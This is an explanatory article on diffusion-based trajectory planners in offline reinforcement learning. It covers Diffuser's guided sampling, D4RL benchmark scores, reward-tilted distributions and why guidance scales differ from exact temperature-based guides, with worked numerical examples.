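# Trajectory diffusion models that plan by guided sampling

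## How a model that generates trajectories becomes a planner

A trajectory diffusion model is a neural network that generates whole sequences of states and actions by gradually removing noise from random input, as image generators do with pixels. If trained on recordings of a robot moving, it produces new, similar recordings. It becomes a planner when something biases generation toward sequences that earn reward or reach a goal, and a control loop then carries out the first action. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to reinforcement learning with Diffuser, a system that later planners build on.

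### Acting well from recorded data

Reinforcement learning concerns controllers that act repeatedly and receive numerical feedback. The state sₜ describes the situation at time step t, for example the joint angles and velocities of a simulated robot. The action aₜ is what the controller does there, such as applying torques to the joints, and the reward rₜ is a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions from states. A trajectory τ strings states and actions together in order. Its return adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

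Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting mildly favours the quicker route. A critic is a learned network that estimates the expected return from a state, an action or an entire plan.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment. If it overrates an action that isn't in the data, it can't discover the mistake by trying that action. The recorded behaviour may also be mediocre, so copying it is not enough.

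The usual benchmark for this setting is *D4RL* (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning; Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). It pairs recorded datasets for training with simulators for testing, across mazes, robot hands, a kitchen and driving. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which have to run or hop forward. Each body comes with datasets of different quality. The "medium" dataset contains a million steps recorded from an agent whose training was stopped early, when it was only half competent. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and inferior behaviour in equal parts. D4RL was also designed to test stitching, which is the ability to get from A to C after training on recordings of trips from A to B and others from B to C.

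Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns as −280.18 for random actions and 12,135.0 for the expert, so a controller with a return of 5,000 scores 42.5. In locomotion, a score of 100 matches the return of an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, but in the simple two-dimensional mazes it matches the return of the hand-written controller that collected the data. A maze score above 100 therefore shows only that a method beat that controller, which may be far from the best possible.

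### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion training begins by spoiling data on purpose. Take a clean trajectory, written τ⁰, and treat it as a long list of numbers. At each of N noise levels, shrink the numbers slightly and add a little Gaussian noise of variance bᵢ. After many such steps nothing of the original remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose recipe Diffuser follows, exploited the fact that one can jump to any noise level i directly:

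τⁱ = cᵢτ⁰ + σᵢε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, cᵢ measures how much of the clean trajectory survives, and σᵢ how much noise has joined it, with cᵢ² + σᵢ² = 1. A network ε_θ receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean data. Suppose one entry of a trajectory is 2, with cᵢ = 0.8, σᵢ = 0.6 and a noise draw of 0.5. The network receives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If it correctly predicts 0.5, the clean entry is (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 2. In practice the network cannot recover the draw exactly, because many clean trajectories could have produced the same noisy one, and training with squared error pushes its prediction toward their average. If half the recorded paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right,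 the best prediction at a high noise level is a path straight through the middle, and it settles on one side only as the noise falls.

The same prediction also yields the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which points from any noisy trajectory toward more probable ones nearby. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the link by differentiating the density of the noisy data. The true score at noise level i equals the average noise, given what the network sees, divided by −σᵢ:

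∇log pᵢ(τⁱ) = −E[ε | τⁱ] / σᵢ

The identity is called Tweedie's formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets it geometrically: for data with plain additive noise, a single step of size σ² up the gradient of the log density gives exactly the best denoised estimate. A network trained only to predict noise therefore learns, at every noise level, which direction leads toward plausible data. Steering by gradients depends on this, because the steering gradient can be added to the learned one.

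Generation runs the noising backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise τᴺ and, for each noise level from N down to 1, computes a mean

μ = [τⁱ − (bᵢ/σᵢ) ε_θ(τⁱ, i)] / √(1 − bᵢ)

and draws τⁱ⁻¹ from a Gaussian around it. Each step removes part of the predicted noise and, until the last, puts a smaller amount of fresh noise back. The fresh noise keeps the outcomes varied. Lu contrasts sampling with optimization on a distribution with two separated peaks of equal mass: an optimizer may correctly return one peak, but a sampler has to visit both, with the right frequencies. A diffusion model with no steering is a sampler in this sense, and it will reproduce bad recorded behaviour as readily as good.

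Trajectory diffusion models use two indices that are easy to confuse. The subscript t is plan time, which counts steps into the imagined future. The superscript i is the noise level, which counts the denoising steps left before the plan is clean. For locomotion, Diffuser uses plans of 32 time steps and 20 noise levels. One pass through the network moves all 32 time steps together from level 20 to level 19, so all future states in the plan are equally noisy at each level. No time passes in the environment during denoising.

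### Why Janner and colleagues merged the model and the planner

Planning with a learned model conventionally has two parts. A network learns the dynamics, or which state follows from a given state and action, and a separate optimizer searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return. Janner and colleagues argued that this division rarely works as described. Errors in the dynamics network can make a sequence's predicted return too high, and a strong optimizer finds these errors. Its plans then resemble adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a network, more than good behaviour. Janner and colleagues observed that practitioners had fallen back on weak search methods that try random action sequences without using gradients.

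Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They optimized action sequences by gradient descent through a learned dynamics model on 50 unseen maze trajectories, and compared the model's predicted distance to the goal with the distance in the simulator. The predicted distance fell as intended, but the simulator distance did not. The cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences and refines the best, showed almost no gap between the two. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) addresses the same weakness by blocking gradients through the model's state inputs, so that the optimizer cannot exploit them.

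Diffuser has no separate optimizer over a dynamics model. Apart from a bias term, planning is just sampling from the trajectory model, so the process that makes trajectories resemble the data also produces the plan. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model inside a conventional optimizer, control was no better than random. They concluded that its effectiveness comes more from coupling modeling with planning than from predictive accuracy. The case for merging the two is good but not conclusive. Agrawal and colleagues kept the model and optimizer separate, retrained the dynamics model on deliberately perturbed inputs, and matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Diffuser also still follows the gradient of one learned network, its return predictor, which can be wrong too.

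### The array and the reweighted distribution

Diffuser stores a plan as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step. The state sits in the upper rows of a column and the action below it:

| t = 0 | t = 1 | … | t = T |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ | … | s_T |
| a₀ | a₁ | … | a_T |

The network treats actions as extra dimensions of the state. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) still uses this array layout, but other planners generate only the states and work out the actions afterwards.

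The model generates every timestep of a trajectory at once. A conventional dynamics model predicts the first state, then the second from the first, and so on, so its errors accumulate. Janner and colleagues had another reason to abandon this order. If a plan must end at a particular goal, the right next state depends on that goal, so information has to flow from the end of the plan to its beginning.

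The network consists of convolutions along the time axis, small filters that slide over the columns and compute each output from only the few columns on either side. A single denoising step can therefore make adjacent stretches of the plan consistent, but not the whole plan. For instance, it can move a state so that it follows from the one before. Over many steps, these adjustments spread along the plan until the two ends have influenced each other, which makes the full plan coherent.

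Because of this locality, the same filters work at any length, so the size of the initial noise array sets the planning horizon, which can change after training. Locality also lets the model join pieces of training trajectories in new ways, called stitching, without explicitly searching for a junction. Janner and colleagues trained the model only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they cross.

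What the model has learned after training is a trajectory prior p(τ), a distribution over plans before any steering. It is worth being clear about its contents. When a single policy π generated the recordings, the probability of a trajectory factors as

p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where P is the environment's own transition rule. The prior thus mixes what the world permits with what the recorded controllers tended to do. An action can be improbable under p because it is physically hopeless or because nobody happened to try it, and the density alone does not separate the two.

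Steering multiplies the prior by a second function:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The function h is large for plans that suit the task. For a goal, h can be zero unless the plan passes through the required state. For reward, Janner and colleagues set h to the exponential of the summed rewards. Suppose the prior p gives probability 0.9 to a common route and 0.1 to a rare one, and h is nine times larger for the rare route. The products of p and h are then equal, so the planner picks each route half the time. A plan with zero probability under p keeps zero probability however large h is, so in theory the prior guards against unrealistic plans. This protection is weaker in practice because a trained network only approximates p and the sampler only approximates the product.

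Because h is separate from the trained model p, the same model can serve many tasks in the same environment. Changing the reward changes h but not p.

### The planning loop, line by line

Janner and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1, Guided Diffusion Planning. Line 1 lists its inputs, which are the trained diffusion model μ_θ, which supplies the mean of each reverse step; a guide J; a guidance scale α; and the covariances Σⁱ, which set how much fresh noise each step adds. The guide is a second network, trained to predict the return from noisy versions of the same recorded trajectories, because it has to rate plans that are still partly noise.

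Line 2 starts the outer loop, which runs until the task ends. In line 3, the controller observes the current state s and fills a new array τᴺ with Gaussian noise. Line 4 starts the inner loop over noise levels, from N down to 1.

Inside the inner loop, line 6 computes μ, the mean that the diffusion model would use with no steering. Line 8 shifts this mean and draws the next, slightly cleaner plan:

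τⁱ⁻¹ ~ N(μ + αΣⁱ∇J(μ), Σⁱ)

The gradient ∇J(μ) is an array of the same shape as the plan, and each entry gives the change in predicted return for a small increase in that state or action. Adding the gradient shifts every column of the plan at once toward higher predicted return. The factor Σⁱ scales this shift with the amount of noise added at each step, so with a fixed α, guidance is strongest early, when the plan is still noisy, and close to zero near the end. Janner and colleagues set α to 0.1 for every task except Hopper with medium-expert data, where they used 0.0001.

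Line 10 overwrites the first state of the plan with the observed state s. The denoising and the nudge both tend to move that entry, and a plan that starts somewhere other than the robot's actual position is of no use. The overwriting happens at every noise level, which gives the neighbouring columns repeated chances to adapt to it. (Lines 5, 7 and 9 are comments.)

When the inner loop ends, the array holds a clean plan, and in line 11 the controller executes its first action, a₀. It then discards the rest, observes the new state and starts again from noise. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control, or model predictive control, and some versions execute the first few actions before replanning. Planning far ahead lets the controller account for distant consequences when it chooses the present action, and replanning often keeps small prediction errors from piling up.

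Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With 20 noise levels, choosing each action requires 20 passes through the diffusion model and a gradient of the guide for each pass. Janner and colleagues reduced this by adding a moderate amount of noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, using a tenth of the usual denoising steps reduced performance only modestly.

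### The locomotion results of 2022

Diffuser averaged 77.5 across the nine combinations of body and dataset in D4RL locomotion, compared with 51.9 for plain imitation of the data. Trajectory Transformer, which generates trajectories piece by piece like a language model, averaged 78.9. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains a critic to be pessimistic about actions absent from the data, averaged 77.6. Diffuser therefore performed about as well as the strong methods of its day but did not beat the best of them. Janner and colleagues acknowledged this and based their case for Diffuser on long-horizon and multi-task problems instead.

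Averaged over the three bodies, Diffuser beat imitation by about 9 points on medium data, 28 on medium-expert and 40 on medium-replay. On Hopper with medium-replay data, Diffuser scored 93.6 and imitation scored 18.1. The large gains came on datasets whose recordings mix good and bad behaviour, where a method that can prefer the better parts ought to help. However, the comparison does not isolate the guide's effect, because the imitation baseline is also a different kind of model and its scores came from earlier papers.

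*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 83.8 for its own diffusion planner on D4RL's kitchen tasks, against 54.1 for Diffuser.

### The main ways to steer

Diffuser uses its return predictor for classifier guidance, in which the gradient of a separate network that scores noisy trajectories shifts each denoising step. Classifier-free guidance doesn't need that network. Instead, the diffusion model takes the desired return as an extra input, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without that input. Decision Diffuser, an early successor to Diffuser, steers by a target return. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) notes that, unlike Diffuser, it obtains its actions from an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action leads from one state to a later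 one. Inpainting fixes chosen entries of the array, such as the start and the goal, and the model fills in the rest. Best-of-N selection leaves the denoising unchanged, samples N plans and executes the one that a critic scores highest. These methods can also be combined. *DPDP* (2026), for example, adds to trajectory-level guidance a critic that rates individual candidate actions by their later consequences.

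## Guidance as reweighting plans by reward

Diffuser weights each plan by the exponential of its summed rewards. Other functions also grow with reward, but Janner and colleagues based their choice of the exponential on control as inference. This framework treats choosing actions as finding the conditional probability of trajectories given that every step went well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the version they used and traces the idea to earlier work on optimal control.

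### Planning as conditioning on success

Control as inference adds one invented variable to each time step. The optimality variable Oₜ is 1 if the step was optimal and 0 if it was not, with probability

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A reward of 0 makes the step optimal with certainty, a reward of −1 with probability 0.37 and a reward of −3 with probability 0.05. Nobody ever observes these variables. The planner proceeds as if all of them had come out as 1, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each trajectory:

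p(τ | O₀ = 1, …, O_T = 1) ∝ p(τ) ∏ₜ exp(rₜ) = p(τ) exp(∑ₜ rₜ)

The last step relies on the exponential. Rewards add up over a trajectory while probabilities multiply, and exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products.

Since no probability exceeds 1, the definition requires rewards of zero or less. Levine notes that this restriction is mild. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the largest possible reward from every step's reward scales the weights of all trajectories of a given length by the same factor, so their probabilities don't change. One can also drop the optimality variables and treat exp(r) simply as a weight.

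In Levine's basic model, all actions are equally probable before conditioning. If the dynamics are deterministic, every feasible trajectory from a given start then has the same prior weight, and only reward distinguishes them. Janner and colleagues replace this uniform prior with a learned trajectory prior, so a trajectory's weight also depends on how the recorded controllers tended to act. Levine notes that a non-uniform action prior is equivalent to a change in the reward. The log probability of an action in the recordings thus acts as a bonus for familiar behaviour, added to the task reward.

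### The reward-tilted distribution

Write J(τ) for the return of a plan and put a factor β ≥ 0 in front of it:

p_β(τ) = p(τ) exp(βJ(τ)) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(βJ(τ))]

This is the reward-tilted distribution, and the constant Z makes its probabilities sum to 1. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write the same distribution with an energy in place of −J and call β the inverse temperature. That term comes from statistical physics, where cooling a system concentrates it in its lowest-energy states.

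At β = 1, the formula is Levine's conditional distribution. When β is another whole number, exp(βJ) is the probability that β independent checks of the whole trajectory all find every step optimal, so β = 3 is like observing success three times.

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and adding a constant to J has no effect because dividing by Z cancels it.

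Lu, Chen and colleagues require only that Z be finite, but this condition can fail. Suppose a plan is a single number x with a standard Gaussian prior, and J = x². The prior density falls like exp(−x²/2) while the weight grows like exp(βx²), so when β is ½ or more, Z is infinite and no tilted distribution exists. Z is always finite if the return has an upper bound.

The exponent can contain a function other than the return. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) reweights a planner's distribution by how well each trajectory agrees with a dynamics model. Sampling directly from the reweighted distribution is intractable, so the method approximates it by alternating between two kinds of update.

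### What the tilted distribution maximizes

The tilted distribution also solves an optimization problem, which has nothing to do with invented variables. Let q be any distribution over plans, and score it by

F(q) = E_q[J(τ)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

The first term is the expected return. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(τ)/p(τ))]

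To find the best q for β > 0, compare it with p_β. Taking logarithms in the definition gives log p_β = log p + βJ − log Z, and therefore

KL(q‖p_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[J] + log Z

Dividing by β and rearranging yields

F(q) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q‖p_β)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so F is largest exactly when q = p_β. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states the conditions for this step, which are that Z, the expected rewards and the KL terms are all finite. The identity holds for both single actions and whole trajectories. Lu, Chen and colleagues use the action version for offline reinforcement learning, where the best policy is the recorded one multiplied by exp(βQ), and Q is a critic's estimate for the action. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves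 the identity for complete sequences of states.

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, write the result in the same form, which also shows that any distribution q falls short of the optimum by exactly (1/β) KL(q‖p_β).

The KL penalty is the log ratio of q's density to the prior's, averaged over plans drawn from q. It is zero when q equals the prior, and Lu notes that it is infinite if q gives any probability to plans outside the prior's support. It also indicates how many plans one would need to draw from the prior to imitate q by reweighting them. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided the log ratio stays close to its average under q. A KL of 3 corresponds to about 20 draws, and a KL of 10 to about 22,000.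 *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies this threshold to sampling rare events, including a case where the reweighted estimate has infinite variance but the KL is finite and still gives a usable sample size.

### Three plans

Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.90 to a common plan with return 0, 0.09 to an uncommon plan with return 1, and 0.01 to a rare plan with return 2. At β = 2, the factors exp(βJ) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives 0.90, 0.67 and 0.55, which sum to Z = 2.11 before rounding. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities.

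| β | Common plan (J = 0) | Uncommon plan (J = 1) | Rare plan (J = 2) | Expected J | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 4.22 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

(Rounding makes the second row sum to 1.01.)

At β = 2, where the penalty is half the KL, the tilted distribution scores 0.83 − 0.46 = 0.37. Consistent with the optimality result, this is higher than the score for keeping the prior unchanged, 0.11, or for always choosing the rare plan, 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. Always choosing the rare plan scores worse than the prior because the extra return is smaller than the penalty for moving so far from the prior at this β.

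As β increases, the uncommon plan, which has the middling return, first gains probability and then loses it. Its probability peaks at 0.32 near β = 2.25, where the rare plan overtakes the common one, so the uncommon plan is never the most probable of the three.

At β = 0 the tilted distribution is the prior. As β grows without limit, all the weight moves to the plans with the highest return among those the prior allows. If several plans tie, they share the weight in proportion to their prior probabilities. In the example, all the weight ends up on the rare plan, and the KL is log 100 ≈ 4.61. The threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis is then 100 draws, the number of draws from the prior in which the rare plan appears once on average.

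### A Gaussian prior

With infinitely many plans, the simplest case again takes a plan to be a single number x with prior N(0,1), but now with return J = x. Completing the square in the exponent gives

exp(−x²/2) exp(βx) = exp(β²/2) exp(−(x − β)²/2)

The tilted distribution is therefore N(β,1). Steering shifts the bell curve by β without changing its width. Even very strong steering does not concentrate the samples around a best plan, because J = x has no maximum.

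The expected return is β and the KL from the prior is β²/2, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. At β = 3 the KL is 4.5, equivalent to about 90 prior draws, and at β = 6 it is 18, equivalent to about 66 million. (The last figure is only an order of magnitude, since the log density ratio has a standard deviation of 6 in that case.)

Equivalently, the expected return is √(2 KL). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, mention a similar pattern in the fine-tuning of language models, which can aim at the same kind of target. Expected reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL during training, which they list as something their Bayesian account does not yet explain. Exact tilting would produce this pattern wherever returns under the prior are close to Gaussian, but the pattern alone does not establish that this is the cause.

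### What turning up β can and cannot do

Under exact sampling, β behaves like a proper dial. Differentiating the expected return with respect to β gives the variance of J under the tilted distribution:

dE[J]/dβ = Var(J)

Expected return rises with β at the rate Var(J), which cannot be negative, so increasing β never lowers it. It stops rising only when all remaining plans have the same J. The KL from the prior grows at the rate β Var(J), so a small further gain in expected return adds β times as much KL. β is therefore the amount of KL per unit of extra return at which the planner stops moving away from the prior.

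Changing β only shifts probability among plans that the prior already allows, so a plan with zero prior probability stays at zero for every β. It also leaves the relative odds of two plans with equal returns unchanged. If a clumsy route is a hundred times as common in the recordings as an elegant one and both have the same return under J, the clumsy route stays a hundred times as likely at every β.

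The guarantee about impossible plans covers only plans whose prior probability is exactly zero. A plan that is a million times less probable than another but has a return higher by 1 becomes the more probable of the two once β exceeds about 13.8. In the Gaussian example, the prior density at x = 10 is exp(−50) times its peak, yet at β = 10 the peak moves to that point. A learned prior may well leave a little probability on plans the environment cannot produce, and a large enough β will make them likely if J gives them high returns. Keeping β moderate protects against such plans much better than the guarantee does.

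Even an exact sampler weights plans by J as written, including any errors in J. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, where the target distribution does not express what the designer wants, from failure to sample from the target. The discussion above assumes an exact sampler, but Lu, Chen and colleagues showed that earlier energy-guided samplers, including Diffuser's, do not guarantee samples from p_β.

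### Sampling from the tilted distribution and maximizing J

A planner could draw a plan at random from p_β, search for the most probable plan under p_β, which amounts to maximizing J(τ) + (1/β) log p(τ), or ignore the prior and maximize J alone. In the three-plan example at β = 2, a random draw has an expected return of 0.83. The most probable plan is still the common one, with a return of 0, while maximizing J gives the rare plan, with a return of 2. All three procedures end up with the rare plan only at large β.

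For long plans, a random sample can look quite different from the most probable plan. If a plan consists of 400 independent standard Gaussian numbers, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but a typical sample lies about 20 units from that point, and almost no samples come close to it.

*Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of this choice outside control. Chen and colleagues tilted a learned distribution of vehicle and aircraft shapes toward low aerodynamic cost. To refine an existing shape, they moved it toward a high-density point of the tilted distribution, using the gradients of the log prior and the predicted cost. To propose new shapes from a picture, they sampled from the same distribution. In simulation, refinement cut a vehicle's drag by 5.8 percent compared with the initial shape, and guided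 sampling cut it by 3.0 percent compared with unguided sampling. Because the baselines differ, these figures do not show which procedure works better. When they minimized cost for aircraft without the prior, some of the results had negative lift.

Korbak and colleagues object to pure maximization for a different reason: even with a perfect reward function, it collapses a language model onto its few best outputs and destroys the variety that made the model useful. This matters less for a controller, which needs only one good action at a time. If J were exact and the environment deterministic, the controller should execute the best feasible plan, and sampling at β = 2, which picks the worthless common plan 43 percent of the time, would be much worse. The stronger reason for a planner to keep β finite is that its J is learned, and a finite β lets the prior keep plans near the recorded trajectories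 that J was trained on.

Random environments complicate the comparison further, since conditioning on success also favours lucky outcomes. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) expresses several kinds of inference in one variational formula, where they differ only in an entropy term. Computing the full conditional distribution uses the whole entropy, and searching for the most probable trajectory uses none. Planning, in the sense of finding the best policy, includes the randomness of the environment but not that of the actions. The paper concludes that the usual forms of inference are adequate for planning only when the environment has little randomness.

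## Why the guidance scale is not exactly a temperature

At every noise level, Diffuser adds α times the gradient of predicted return. In general, this does not produce the reward-tilted distribution; if it did, α would equal β. The formula for the tilted distribution covers only clean plans, but the sampler has to steer plans that are still partly noise. Lu and colleagues worked out the correct guide for these noisy plans.

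### The correct guide for a noisy plan

Take clean plans drawn from the tilted distribution p_β and add noise to them in the usual way. To sample from p_β, one needs the score of these noisy plans at each level i. It equals the unguided score plus one extra gradient:

∇log p_β,ᵢ(τⁱ) = ∇log pᵢ(τⁱ) + ∇Vᵢ(τⁱ), where Vᵢ(τⁱ) = log E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

The expectation averages over all clean plans τ⁰ that could have produced the noisy plan τⁱ, weighting each by its probability under the unguided model.

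The proof is short. Write k(τⁱ | τ⁰) for the density of the noising step, which is the same with and without tilting. The density of the noisy tilted plans is then

p_β,ᵢ(τⁱ) = (1/Z) ∫ k(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) exp(βJ(τ⁰)) dτ⁰

By Bayes' rule, k(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) = pᵢ(τⁱ) p(τ⁰ | τⁱ). Moving pᵢ(τⁱ) outside the integral leaves pᵢ(τⁱ) E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ] / Z, and taking the gradient of its logarithm gives the result.

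Diffuser instead trains its return predictor with squared error, so even with unlimited data the predictor converges to the average return E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ]. Multiplying this by β gives the average of a logarithm, but the theorem requires the logarithm of an average. Another common method, diffusion posterior sampling, needs no return predictor for noisy plans. It denoises the plan in one step and evaluates J on the result, so its guide is βJ(E[τ⁰ | τⁱ]). This is also inexact, and Lu and colleagues expect its error to be larger because J can be a much more complicated function than the logarithm.

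Expanding the exact guide in powers of β shows when the average return is good enough:

Vᵢ = β E[J | τⁱ] + (β²/2) Var(J | τⁱ) + …

The mean-return guide keeps only the first term, so it is accurate when β is small. Its gradient is also exact if the return, given the noisy plan, is Gaussian with the same variance for every noisy plan. This holds for the Gaussian prior with J = x, where tilting shifts the distribution without changing its shape. In other cases the missing terms matter, and the variance term gives more weight to noisy plans whose return is still uncertain.

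### An example with two outcomes

Suppose a noisy plan can have come from only two clean plans, a good one with return 1 and a bad one with return 0. Let w be the probability, given the noisy plan, that it came from the good one. The exact guide is log(1 + w(e^β − 1)), and its slope with respect to w is

(e^β − 1) / (1 + w(e^β − 1))

The mean-return guide is βw, so its slope is always β. At β = 5, the exact slope is about 59.6 when w = 0.01 and 1.97 when w = 0.5. The mean-return guide is therefore about twelve times too weak when the good plan looks unlikely, and about two and a half times too strong when the two plans are equally likely. It is too weak below w ≈ 0.19 and too strong above it. No fixed α can correct this, because any multiplier that fixes the slope at one value of w makes it worse at another.

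An identity in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, helps to show what this does to the plan. When noise is simply added to the data, the exact gradient times the noise variance equals the denoised average under the tilted distribution minus the ordinary denoised average. Each guide therefore moves the denoised estimate along the straight line through the two plans. If the bad plan is at position 0 and the good plan at position 1, the unguided estimate is at w. At β = 5 the guides move it as follows:

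| Unguided position w | Slope of exact guide | Position with exact guide | Position with mean-return guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The exact guide always leaves the estimate between the two plans. The mean-return guide barely moves the estimate when the good plan looks unlikely, but later pushes it well past the good plan, to a point that is not an average of any plans in the data.

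The guide that evaluates J at the denoised mean depends on the values of J between the two plans, where there may be no data. If J rises linearly along the line between them, this guide is the same as the mean-return guide. If J jumps from 0 to 1 halfway, as a reward for reaching a goal might, J's gradient is zero almost everywhere and the guide provides no steering.

### Learning the exact guide

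Lu and colleagues proposed contrastive energy prediction, a way to train a network f on the exact guide. Training adds noise to a batch of K clean samples and passes the noisy versions through f. A softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials, turns the K outputs into predicted probabilities. The labels come from applying the same softmax to βJ for the clean samples. For two samples with returns of 1 and 0 and β = 5, the labels are 0.993 and 0.007. The loss is the cross-entropy between the labels and the predicted probabilities.

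This works because the same noisy sample can come from many clean ones. Over training, the weights exp(βJ) average to E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ], the quantity inside the logarithm of the exact guide. Since the network only compares samples within a batch, it learns the guide up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The proof only covers labels that are not divided by their sum. Dividing them makes training more stable but introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows.

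Their experiments steer single actions with a critic instead of whole plans with a return predictor, though the theorem covers both. They compared four ways of using the critic on the D4RL locomotion tasks and on AntMaze, in which a simulated ant-like robot has to walk through a maze:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive energy prediction | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Best of 50 unguided actions | 76.9 | 63.0 |
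| Mean-return guide | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Squared error on exponentials | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The method in the last row trains the network so that exp(f) matches exp(βJ). With unlimited data it also converges to the exact guide, but it performed worst because the exponentials make training unstable when J comes from a noisy critic. A training objective with the right optimum can therefore still produce a poor guide. The gap between the contrastive and mean-return guides may be somewhat inflated. Lu and colleagues changed only the training objective and kept the other hyperparameters fixed. If those included the guidance scales, the mean-return guide ran at scales chosen for the contrastive guide.

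### Why multiplying the guide is different from raising β

Lu and colleagues multiplied their guide's gradient by a guidance scale, even though they had trained the guide to be exact. They fixed β at 3 in every task and tried scales from 1 to 10 for locomotion. The best scale ranged from 2 for Hopper with medium-expert data to 10 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d with medium data. In simple two-dimensional experiments, a scale of 1 was enough. They suspect that in harder tasks the network is not expressive enough to represent the guide at high β, so a larger scale is needed to compensate.

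Setting the scale to 2 at β = 5 has a different effect from raising β to 10. In the two-outcome example with w = 0.5, doubling β raises the exact slope only from 1.97 to 2.00, because the estimate is already almost at the good plan. Doubling the scale raises the slope to 3.95 and moves the estimate to 1.49, past the good plan. At w = 0.01, doubling β raises the slope from 59.6 to 99.5. Raising β therefore increases the slope mainly where the good plan still looks unlikely, whereas raising the scale multiplies the slope by the same factor everywhere. With a scale other than 1, even a perfectly learned guide generally does not produce samples from p_β.

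### Classifier-free guidance and target returns

Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance toward a target return y. During training, a blank sometimes replaces the recorded return, so one network learns both the conditional and the unconditional score. The sampler combines the two:

guided score = ∇log pᵢ(τⁱ) + ω[∇log pᵢ(τⁱ | y) − ∇log pᵢ(τⁱ)]

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals ∇log pᵢ(y | τⁱ), the gradient of a classifier that nobody had to train separately.

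At ω = 1, the guided score is the conditional score, and a perfect network would sample exactly from p(τ | y). This distribution also differs from the tilted one, because it contains only plans with return y, while the tilted distribution contains plans of every return and gives more weight to those with higher returns.

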